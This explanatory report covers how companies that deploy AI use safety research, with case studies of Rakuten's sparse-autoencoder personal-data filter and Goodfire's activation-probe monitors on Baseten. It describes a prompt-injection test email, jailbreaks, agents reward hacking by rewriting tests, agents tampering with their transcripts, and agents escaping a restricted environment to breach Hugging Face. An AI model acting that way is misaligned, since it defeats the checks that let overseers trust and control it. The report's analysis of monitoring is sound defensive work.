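# How businesses outside the AI laboratories use AI safety research

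## Safety research, the companies that use AI, and the routes between them

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Much of it comes from universities and frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the organisations that use those models, such as banks, retailers, hospitals and insurers, rent or download a model that someone else trained and build it into a help desk, a coding tool or a loan process. Safety research protects people in those settings only if its findings reach these organisations in a form they can use.

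Few organisations make AI models, but many use them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that industry accounts for over 90% of notable models, that a small number of organisations control the most advanced systems, and that 88% of organisations use AI in some way. The figure for use is lower in data from the payments company Ramp, where 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to the newsletter Big Technology. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading AI companies' own papers increasingly concern the stage before a model's release. The businesses that use AI, however, encounter a model only after its release.

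### Laboratories, vendors and deployers

Users often get a laboratory's model through a software vendor, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product. Harvey, for example, sells law firms a tool that reviews contracts. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, whoever trained the model, so a law firm that uses Harvey is a deployer. The focus here is on deployers that don't train frontier models, and laboratories and vendors matter as their suppliers.

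European law uses similar terms but defines them differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented model and runs it under its own brand therefore seems to be both, because "putting into service" covers a company's own use. Outsourcing makes the roles harder to assign. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a company must have over a contractor's work before it counts as the provider.

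Microsoft is both an AI laboratory and a software vendor. It traces its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to voluntary commitments that it and "fifteen other AI labs" made in May 2024. In June 2026, Suleyman (2026), the head of its AI division, announced in *Building a hill-climbing machine* seven models that Microsoft had trained itself, including one for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. But most companies know Microsoft as a seller of software. In a survey of chief information officers by the investment firm a16z, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, adoption of the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot was 94%. It makes sense to classify companies by role. When a bank's staff use Copilot, Microsoft is the supplier and the bank is the deployer, whichever laboratory trained the underlying model.

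Some deployers are becoming something close to suppliers as well. Microsoft and the American hospital group Mayo Clinic are jointly developing a health model that Mayo will own and use first in its own hospitals. Once the model has been validated, other organisations will be able to get it through Microsoft's cloud service.

### Five kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of their work changes the model through training, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for help with fraud. A retailer that builds a support assistant on such a model gets these refusals without doing that training itself.

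A guardrail is a separate filter that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. An insurer might use one to remove card numbers from customers' messages and block any reply that quotes another customer's policy. The Stack, in *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*, counts it as an advantage that Microsoft trained one of its models for safety instead of adding guardrails afterwards. For a deployer, guardrails complement safety training more than they compete with it, because general training can't teach a model one insurer's private rules.

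Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, including by examining its internal computations. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An online shop could train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from these numbers, to flag customer messages that contain a home address. Some teams first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

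Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults before others do. Suppose a company wants to give its staff an agent that sorts email and looks up files. An agent is a system in which a model takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task. The company's testers might send an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the test has exposed a weakness to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction.

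Evaluation means measuring a system's behaviour on a chosen set of tasks. Companies need it even when they have changed nothing, because suppliers retire models. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the retiring model and its replacement, and to compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. When there are too many outputs for people to read, a company can use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the answers. Companies call much of this work responsible AI, a term that also covers fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability.

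### What a company can see and change

How much of this a company can do itself depends on its access to the model. A closed model stays on its provider's servers, and the customer sends text and gets text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model on their own machines. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as closed, and models from DeepSeek and Mistral as open-weight.

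Researchers who study audits use a finer scale of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as choosing inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on one's own examples). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares auditing a model to testing a car. An auditor with black-box access can crash-test the car, while one with the weights can also inspect every part.

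A company that uses a closed model can still rewrite the prompt, choose which tools the model may call, narrow the permissions of those tools, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. These controls can be effective. An assistant that has no permission to send email cannot leak a contract by email, however an attacker words the instruction. A company that runs an open-weight model can do all of this and can also read the activations, attach a probe and retrain the model. It can therefore apply research on activations directly, while the customer of a closed model has to wait for the provider to do so.

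Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but customers cannot count on keeping it. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though its own list shows only three months for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Suleyman says that Microsoft, by contrast, will let developers tune the weights of its new models.

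Estimates of how much companies use open-weight models vary widely. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) puts open models at 19% of enterprise usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models. Open models have a far higher share on gateways, which are services that pass requests to many different models. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that they made up 62% of the text volume on Vercel's gateway on 22 August, but warns against treating one gateway as representative of the market. Customers probably use gateways because they want to mix models, so Menlo's figure may be the better guide to companies in general.

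Even 19% overstates how many companies can examine a model's internals. Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves, because hosting firms will run them for a fee. A company that uses a hosted open-weight model gets text back, much as it would from a closed provider, unless the host exposes the activations or monitors them on the company's behalf. Retraining is rarer still. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), an account of the Menlo survey, reports that 10% of AI developers train models further, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those developers rely on outside partners.

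The main obstacle is upkeep. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of open-model users had one in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The open-model users complained about deployment, scaling and maintenance, and seldom about the models' quality. Large enterprises did little better with open models than small firms, so money alone does not seem to solve the problem.

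### Counting a detector's mistakes

Guardrails and probes are both detectors, and a detector can fail by missing a true case or raising a false alarm. Suppose a company runs a detector for personal data on 1,000 messages, 100 of which contain such data.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message contains personal data | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Message is harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

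Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are true cases, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.71

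The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a useless detector can't score well. A detector that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

Precision also depends on how common the true cases are, and they are often much rarer in live traffic than in a test set. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 10,000 messages of which only 100 contain personal data, it still catches 80 but now also flags 495 harmless messages. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 0.24, and staff who check the alarms by hand open about six harmless messages for every one that contains personal data. If a supplier quotes recall and a false-positive rate without saying how rare the true cases were, the buyer can't estimate this workload.

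### Five routes from a finding to a company

The most common route is probably for the supplier to build research findings into the model or product, which requires the least work from the deployer. Menlo estimates that frontier laboratories receive 69% of what enterprises spend on deploying AI, and whatever safety work went into their models comes with the purchase. Other examples are the defence of workplace assistants against prompt injection and monitors inside open-weight models on a hosting platform, where the supplier is the host rather than the laboratory that trained the model. The deployer doesn't have to understand the protection, but a deployer that doesn't understand it can hardly check it. Suppliers also don't cover every risk. Under Microsoft's framework, the companies that integrate its models must test for and mitigate some risks that depend on the setting, such as discrimination.

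A company can also use open-source tools. OpenAI is shutting its hosted evaluation service on 30 November 2026 and refers customers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing program. For example, a company that has fine-tuned a model can use such a tool to check it again with published safety tests. The tool may be free, but someone has to choose the tests, run them and decide what result is good enough.

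Specialist start-ups sell the expertise that most companies using AI lack. The Japanese internet group Rakuten worked on its personal-data detector with one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire.

Sometimes a company looks for a research method because it has a legal or contractual duty to meet. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so they had a use for research on explaining models long before language models were widely used. A large customer can create a similar need by requiring a security test in a contract.

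The last route is in-house research, in which a company's own staff turn published ideas into tests and controls that suit its systems. Companies devise tests and limits for their agents this way, because only the company knows which of its tools can move money or delete records. This route is demanding for companies that lack AI expertise, and chief information officers in the a16z survey gave a shortage of in-house AI talent as one reason for preferring closed models. Companies can also combine routes, for example by turning to a start-up to meet a legal duty.

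### What counts as adoption

Saying that a company has adopted a piece of research can mean any of four things. The weakest is that someone there has read the paper, which doesn't commit the company to anything. A conference talk or a citation in a policy document is enough to show that someone has read it.

The next step is a pilot, a trial on stored data or with a small group of users. The evidence for a pilot is usually test scores such as recall and F1. Running a control on live traffic goes further, because real requests pass through it every day and the company has to accept the delay, computing expense and false alarms. Evidence for this step should include a statement from the company, not only from its supplier, that the control is in production, preferably with the volume it handles and what happens after an alarm.

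The highest step is a control shown to reduce harm. High recall does not establish this, even on live traffic, because recall measures detections rather than leaks, losses and wrong decisions. A detector can catch 95% of cases while staff dismiss its alarms or attackers switch to new wording that it misses. Business use of AI shows a similar gap between running a system and gaining from it. In a Gartner survey cited by Big Technology, only 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had got significant or transformational value from AI. To show that a safety control works, a company would have to compare incidents with and without it, before and after its introduction or across two groups of users. Serious incidents are rare enough that the comparison may take years, and few companies will leave half their customers unprotected for that long.

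## Rakuten's detector for personal data

Rakuten uses a guardrail, built with Goodfire from interpretability research, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in live customer messages to its AI agent. Staff of both companies described the system in October 2025 in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. They call it the first known enterprise use of sparse autoencoders for language-model guardrails.

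The agent, Rakuten AI, works across the group's services. It launched in full on 30 July 2025, as a web app and inside the messaging app of Rakuten's mobile network (Rakuten, 2025). Rakuten went to a specialist for the detector even though it has far more expertise than most deployers. According to Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025), Rakuten's AI team has 1,000 people and "thousands" of Nvidia chips, and the group trains some of its own smaller language models.

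### What Rakuten needed

Rakuten wanted to keep customers' personal data from reaching the outside companies whose models it uses, according to Goodfire's sales page *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, which dates its partnership with Rakuten to 2024. For example, a customer who asks about a late parcel may type a full address, and without a filter the agent could send it to a model provider along with the question.

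The filter had to work in both English and Japanese, and it had to be fast and cheap to run because it had to check every message. It also needed very high recall, because Rakuten can't take back an address once it has left the company, while a false alarm only removes a harmless word. Too many false alarms would still be a problem, because the agent can't answer a question if its key words have been removed.

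Rakuten also ruled out training on real customers' data, so Goodfire worked without access to Rakuten's live traffic and trained its classifiers on messages written by a language model. Real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data, so a detector that does very well on the invented messages can still fail on real ones.

Mark Bissell, an engineer at Goodfire, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that Rakuten also needed a label for each token (a word or piece of a word) rather than one for the whole message. With token labels, Rakuten can remove an address and leave the rest of the message intact. Bissell also recalled that the way Japanese text splits into tokens caused a lot of bugs.

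### How the detector works

The filter uses a side model, a small language model that processes the customer's message but doesn't answer it. Goodfire chose Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Because the filter takes its activations from the side model, the agent's main model can be a closed one. This works for personal data because whether a message contains an address doesn't depend on which model processes it. A company would need the main model's own activations to learn something about that model, such as whether it was unsure of its answer.

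The side model takes the message in sections of up to 128 tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. Goodfire collects the token's activations after layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers:

h = f⁽¹²⁾(x, t)

Here x is the message, t is the position of the token, and f⁽¹²⁾ is the side model up to layer 12. The simplest detector is a classifier that takes h as its input, which Goodfire calls an activation probe:

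p = clf(h)

The output p is one of five labels: name, address, phone, email or none.

A single number in h seldom means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Leaving out constant terms:

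z = BatchTopK(W_enc h)

ĥ = W_dec z

Training adjusts W_enc and W_dec, which are tables of weights, to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². BatchTopK keeps only the largest values across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. (Many other SAEs keep z sparse by adding a penalty to the error, λ‖z‖₁, which grows with the size of the entries in z.) Since only a few entries can be nonzero for each token, training tends to make each entry, called a feature, stand for something that recurs in text, such as surnames or street numbers. This step needs no labelled text. Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese web pages and made z eight times as long as h, which gives 32,768 features.

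Goodfire then froze the encoder, set the decoder aside and trained a classifier on the features:

p = clf(z)

This detector is the SAE probe. Its classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree is a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 4,018 is above 2.5.

Suppose a customer types "Please resend my order to Aiko Mori, 12 Sakura Street," and each word is one token. "Mori" is a common surname but also the Japanese word for forest, so a list of surnames can't show which is meant. The side model computes the activations for "Mori" from that word and everything before it, including "Aiko" and the request to send something. The encoder turns these 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, nearly all zero. One active feature might respond to surnames and another to parcel recipients. The trees label "Mori" as name. They label "12", "Sakura"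 and "Street" as address and the opening words as none. Rakuten can then forward "Please resend my order to NAME, ADDRESS" to the main model.

### What Goodfire measured

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with three other kinds of trained detector: the activation probe, the attention probe and DeBERTa. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and combines the tokens' activations before it classifies. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to label personal data directly. Goodfire separately compared the SAE probe with LLM judges.

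The trained detectors were tested on three sets of messages, each containing both English and Japanese. The first contained synthetic messages like those used in training. The second mixed these with synthetic messages that Goodfire had made to resemble Rakuten's traffic more closely. The third contained real messages from Rakuten.

| What Goodfire compared | Test data | Result for the SAE probe | Where the figures are |
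|---|---|---|---|
| Activation and attention probes | All three sets | Better, above all on real messages | Charts only |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | All three sets | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial ones | Charts only |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | Not stated in the text | F1 of 96% against 51% | Text |
| Larger models as judges | Not stated in the text | Similar accuracy at 10 to 500 times lower cost | Text |
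| Activation probes, by language | Data like the training set | Better in Japanese and in mixed text, but not in English alone | Charts only |
| Activation probes, with wrong labels in training | Not stated in the text | Generally better | Charts only |

Goodfire scored whole items, such as a full address, in two ways. An exact match requires the detector to mark precisely the right tokens, and a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them as personal data of any kind. If the detector marks "Sakura Street" but misses "12", it scores a partial match but not an exact one. Neither score measures how often personal data leaks, because a partial match can leave half a phone number unmarked, and the detector can fail the exact test by also marking the comma before an item, which leaks nothing.

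The F1 score of 96% also gives only a rough idea of recall, which was Rakuten's main concern. Recall could be anywhere from about 92% to 100%. A detector with that score could find all the personal data, or it could raise no false alarms but miss 77 of every 1,000 items. And if Goodfire measured the score on synthetic messages, it is weak evidence of how well the detector performs on Rakuten's customers.

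Goodfire concludes from the gap between 96% and 51% that a model's internals can contain information that is hard to extract by prompting. This is probably right, but the gap exaggerates the difficulty, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the judge had only a prompt. An appendix also indicates that the multilingual probe used the base version of Llama, which Meta had not tuned to follow instructions. If the judge used the same version, some of the gap comes from that lack of tuning.

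According to Goodfire, using GPT-5 Mini as a judge costs about 10 times as much as the probe, and using Claude Opus 4.1 costs about 500 times as much, with similar accuracy. The sales page gives the lower multiple as 15. A judge costs more because it is usually a larger model and has to write out its verdict, while the probe needs only one pass through a small model. Goodfire acknowledges that an activation probe, which doesn't use the SAE, would save as much.

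Bissell told Latent Space that a probe adds almost no delay. That is true when the probe runs on a model that is already processing the text. Rakuten seems to run its side model only for the filter, so the filter adds all of that model's computation. A message going to an outside provider also has to wait until the check is finished.

### Why earlier studies found the opposite

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE probe won, because two careful studies earlier in 2025 had found that SAE probes usually do no better than plain probes and often do worse.

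Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five ordinary kinds of probe would improve results. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. Adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. The probes also gave no meaningful gain when training data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, where the researchers had expected them to help.

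SAE probes also performed poorly when the text changed. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that responded to the phrase "living room". They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. This failure would be a serious problem for a company with customers in two languages. Goodfire trained its SAE on Japanese as well as English, which may have helped to avoid it.

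In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some in jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks absent from training. A plain linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this new data. SAE probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new data. Plain probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had evidently discarded some of the relevant information. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority as a result.

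Goodfire offers several explanations for the difference. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. The earlier studies mostly classified whole prompts, while Rakuten's task required a label for every token. Much of Rakuten's text is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The SAE probe had no advantage on English alone, which fits this last explanation. However, the Japanese-only test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so its results are not directly comparable.

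Goodfire also suggests that its SAE did well because it was small. It had eight times as many features as h has numbers, while most earlier studies used SAEs with 32 times as many. A larger SAE can split one concept among several features, and a probe with few training examples may then learn only some of them. But the SAE in the Japanese-only test had a ratio of 32 and still beat the activation probe. This makes small size look less important, although that test used data like the training set, so size could still matter on real messages.

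Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space that another reason was the noise in Rakuten's data. She said that plain probes had beaten SAE probes in many of the company's other projects, including some with good datasets. To test the effect of noise, Goodfire gave between 1% and 50% of the personal-data tokens in training the wrong type, for example by marking a name as an address. The SAE probe generally stayed ahead, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had flipped up to half of their labels between true and false and found no such advantage. Unlike those flips, Goodfire's noise mixes up the types of personal data but never marks a name as harmless, so a detector could learn from these labels and still remove the right words.

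The choice of classifier may matter too. Goodfire's main activation probe used XGBoost, which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. Trees usually test one number at a time. This works well for SAE features, which are meant to have separate meanings, but poorly for raw activations, whose information is spread over many numbers. The attention probes, which combine those numbers directly, did better on real messages than the activation probes, which is consistent with the trees being part of the problem. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, which combines the numbers too, but preferred XGBoost because it performed better. However, Goodfire reports no logistic-regression result on real messages, and the method that does best on synthetic data may not do best on real data.

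SAE gains have disappeared before when researchers used stronger baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found better baselines. In one of their comparisons, SAE probes that used every token in a prompt beat the ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, but the share fell to 8.7% when the team added an attention probe to the baselines. Goodfire's comparison included several variants of attention probes, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

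### The fine-tuned alternative

The most serious challenge to the SAE probe comes from Goodfire's own comparison, in which a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, considerably smaller than Llama, matched the probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. One likely reason is that DeBERTa uses the words on both sides of each token. Llama uses only those that come before, so when it reaches "12" in the invented message, it has not yet processed "Sakura Street". Goodfire says that companies should not use probes in some settings.

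Its argument for probes is that they are easier to extend. If Rakuten later wanted to remove passport numbers as well, it would have to retrain DeBERTa and check that the model still caught addresses, or run another model beside it. With the side model already in place, Rakuten could train one more small classifier on the same activations, which would add almost no computation at run time and leave the existing labels unaffected. This is a good reason for a company with many rules to choose probes, though a company that only needs to find four kinds of personal data would probably do better to fine-tune a small model.

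The argument applies equally to SAE probes and plain ones, since both are equally easy for a company to add. An SAE adds features that people can inspect. If the detector relied on a feature for polite greetings instead of one for names, an engineer could notice before customers' data leaked. Goodfire says that the features its probe uses are very interpretable but has not published that analysis.

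There is some evidence that such inspection helps. A feature for question marks showed Smith and colleagues that their harmless examples included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by learning that difference, so they corrected the data. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar faults in datasets, but they could also find them with ordinary probes. Ready-made SAEs and tools for labelling their features may save engineers time, even if they reveal little that other methods would miss.

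### Evidence from the live system

Most of the evidence that the detector is effective comes from Goodfire, which sells this kind of work. Deng told Latent Space that the detector processes all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Several months of live use should have produced figures for missed items, false alarms and delay, but neither company appears to have published any. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. Rakuten could hardly release its customers' messages, but other researchers could run the same methods on another company's data.

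Rakuten's own documents confirm that it filters personal data, but not that it uses SAEs to do so. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), Rakuten says it uses guardrails to remove personal data from the inputs and outputs of generative models. It answered "N/A" to a question about its research on safety and interpretability, although its partnership with Goodfire had begun in 2024.

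Two Rakuten managers described the company's guardrails to a Japanese government working group on 17 October 2025, eleven days before Goodfire published its account. Their slides on the group's AI safety measures, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), cover filters for personal data, prompt injection and harmful content, but don't mention Goodfire or SAEs. The main example is the sales assistant for Rakuten's mobile network, which is a separate product from Rakuten AI. The slides also cite a patented method for masking personal data, with an application number from 2023, before the partnership began. Rakuten may well use different filters in different products.

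Saito and Hirate give figures for the quality of the mobile assistant's answers, but the slides contain no comparable figure for the personal-data filter. The assistant's share of correct answers rose from just under 70% to more than 85%, the threshold for release, by mid-December 2024. Staff checked real questions and answers by hand for over six months to build the training data.

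## Internal monitors for open-weight models on a hosting platform

Rakuten's detector runs on a separate small model, so it can find an address in a message but gives no information about the model that answers. In October 2026 Goodfire launched monitors that read the answering model's own activations. They are available to customers of Baseten, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. The monitors use probes to check an agent's session as it runs and pass suspicious sessions on for closer inspection.

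The host matters here because the strongest open-weight models are too large for most companies to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 and the open frontier*. That is about 350 times as many as the Llama model in Rakuten's filter. The weights alone take up more than 1.4 terabytes, and Baseten runs them on specialised Nvidia systems. Collecting activations from such a model is another engineering problem, which Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* attributes partly to size and partly to more complex designs, long reasoning and tool use. A host can solve these problems once for all its customers. Baseten handles more than a billion model calls a day, according to SVDaily's *Baseten Reels In $1.5 Billion Series F* (2026), so a monitor in its service could reach many deployers that would never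 build one.

Other hosts are also trying out interpretability methods. Fireworks AI applied the Jacobian Lens, a technique from Anthropic researchers, to Kimi K3, though as an experiment and not as a safety product. Before a model writes anything, the technique shows which words it is likely to use.

### The signal that the probes read

A month before the launch, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) described probes for reward hacking, which is getting a good score on a task without doing what the task's author wanted. A company might see this when a coding agent, asked to fix a program that fails its tests, rewrites the tests instead.

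Goodfire looked for an internal signal of this behaviour with a method called difference-in-means. The researchers took simple synthetic code examples, averaged the activations for each of two groups, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean(h in examples with reward hacking) − mean(h in examples without it)

The result, d, is a direction in activation space. The dot product d · h measures how far new activations h point in that direction, and a high value suggests reward hacking.

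A direction found this way might reflect an accident of the examples, such as their length. To check, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated the direction most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast in use. Another described an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. Neither has much in common with the code examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably tracks something like that idea.

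According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it monitors the agent's written reasoning, and they generalize well beyond their training data. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and Goodfire points out that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Goodfire also argues that using a second language model to judge every output is too slow and expensive, whereas a probe can use activations that the host's model has already computed.

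Goodfire sells this technology, so evidence from others is useful. The abstract listed for the conference talk *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* reports on probes that detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the text suggests serious harm could follow. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic data and found an average AUC above 0.91 on varied real-world data, comparable to medium-sized language models used as monitors. This supports the general method, though not Goodfire's particular probes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for safety. They consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the serious failures that tests of outward behaviour miss.

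### What the published error rates mean

Secondary reports of the Baseten launch give two pairs of figures. In the first, for Kimi K3, the monitors caught 93% of bad sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones, at about $185 per million exchanges. In the second, they caught 94% and flagged 8.7%. It is unclear whether the second pair describes a different model, threshold or stage of the system. Both pairs look more like results for the first stage, the probes, than for the whole system, since closer inspection should remove most of the false alarms.

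If the two pairs did describe one detector at two thresholds, the looser setting would be a poor tradeoff. In 100,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, it would catch one more bad session but flag about 3,200 more harmless ones.

A buyer would also need to know what Goodfire counted as a bad session. A probe that is good at detecting when an agent cheats on a test may be poor at detecting when a user directs an agent to steal data. The unit used to measure false alarms also matters. If a detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of harmless exchanges instead of harmless sessions, and its errors were independent, a harmless session of 20 exchanges would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

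Even if the figures hold exactly as reported, their value depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and 100 of them are bad. The monitor catches 93 of these. It also flags 5.5% of the 99,900 harmless sessions, about 5,495. Staff therefore receive about 5,590 alarms, of which 93 are true:

precision = 93 ÷ 5,588 ≈ 1.7%

The same detector looks excellent when bad sessions are common:

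| Share of sessions that are bad | Precision at 93% recall and 5.5% false positives | Precision at 94% recall and 8.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The top row resembles the conditions in Goodfire's September research. On three common tests for agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models. It counted behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Agents have more opportunity to do these things on a public test than in a company's purchasing system, so a business could have a far lower rate of bad sessions. It can't know its own rate until it has checked a random sample by hand.

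*Beyond the Prompt*, from the software company Snowflake, reports results from a detector used on its own staff's agent sessions. The detector uses the record of an agent's messages and actions, not its activations. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 as dangerous and 561 as authorised work. Another 2 were possible detections, and 26 needed more context. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if all the unresolved cases were dangerous. The reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so recall cannot be calculated from these figures.

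### What a second stage has to do

The probes' precision is 1.7%, which is too low for a company to stop sessions based on their flags alone. Halting every flagged session would interrupt 59 harmless ones for each bad one. But the company can use the flags to select sessions for a more intensive check, which then has to cover only 5,590 sessions instead of 100,000.

The requirement for that stage is easiest to work out with odds, the ratio of bad sessions to harmless ones. An alarm multiplies the odds by the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate:

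odds after the first stage = (100 ÷ 99,900) × (0.93 ÷ 0.055) ≈ 1 ÷ 59

For half of the final alarms to be true, the second stage must raise the odds that a flagged session is bad by another factor of 59. If it keeps 95% of the bad sessions it receives, it can keep only 1.6% of the harmless ones. Staff would then receive about 177 alarms, and the two stages together would catch 88% of bad sessions. For 80% of the alarms to be true, the second stage could keep only 0.4% of the harmless sessions.

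A second stage no more accurate than the first would still cut staff review time from 466 hours to about 32, if each alarm takes five minutes. It would pass on 86 bad sessions and about 302 harmless ones, a precision of 22%. Labour is a larger expense than the monitoring, which costs $185 for all 100,000 sessions at the reported price if each session has ten exchanges. It isn't clear whether that price includes the closer inspection.

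These calculations assume that the second stage makes its mistakes independently of the first, which is optimistic because a harmless session that set off the probes is likely to set off another detector too. A second probe on the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A language model that reads the whole session has different evidence, but may still lack the information needed to tell whether the session is harmless. Most of Snowflake's false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. To clear these sessions, the reviewers needed to know what the user had asked for and whether the user was allowed to do it.

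A host doesn't have that information unless its customer supplies it. Privacy rules can also limit the records a host keeps. Baseten promises not to store prompts or responses when customers use Kimi K3 through Microsoft's Foundry service. Those customers would have to keep their own session records for staff to read when an alarm arrived.

OpenAI has the staff and records to run such a system on its own models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Activation probes first look for patterns, reviewer models then examine the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment,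 more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Replaying a known attack is an easy test because the designers know what to catch. In September, however, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A deployer that buys only the probes would still need the other layers and staff to review the alerts.

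### Why few companies can use such tools

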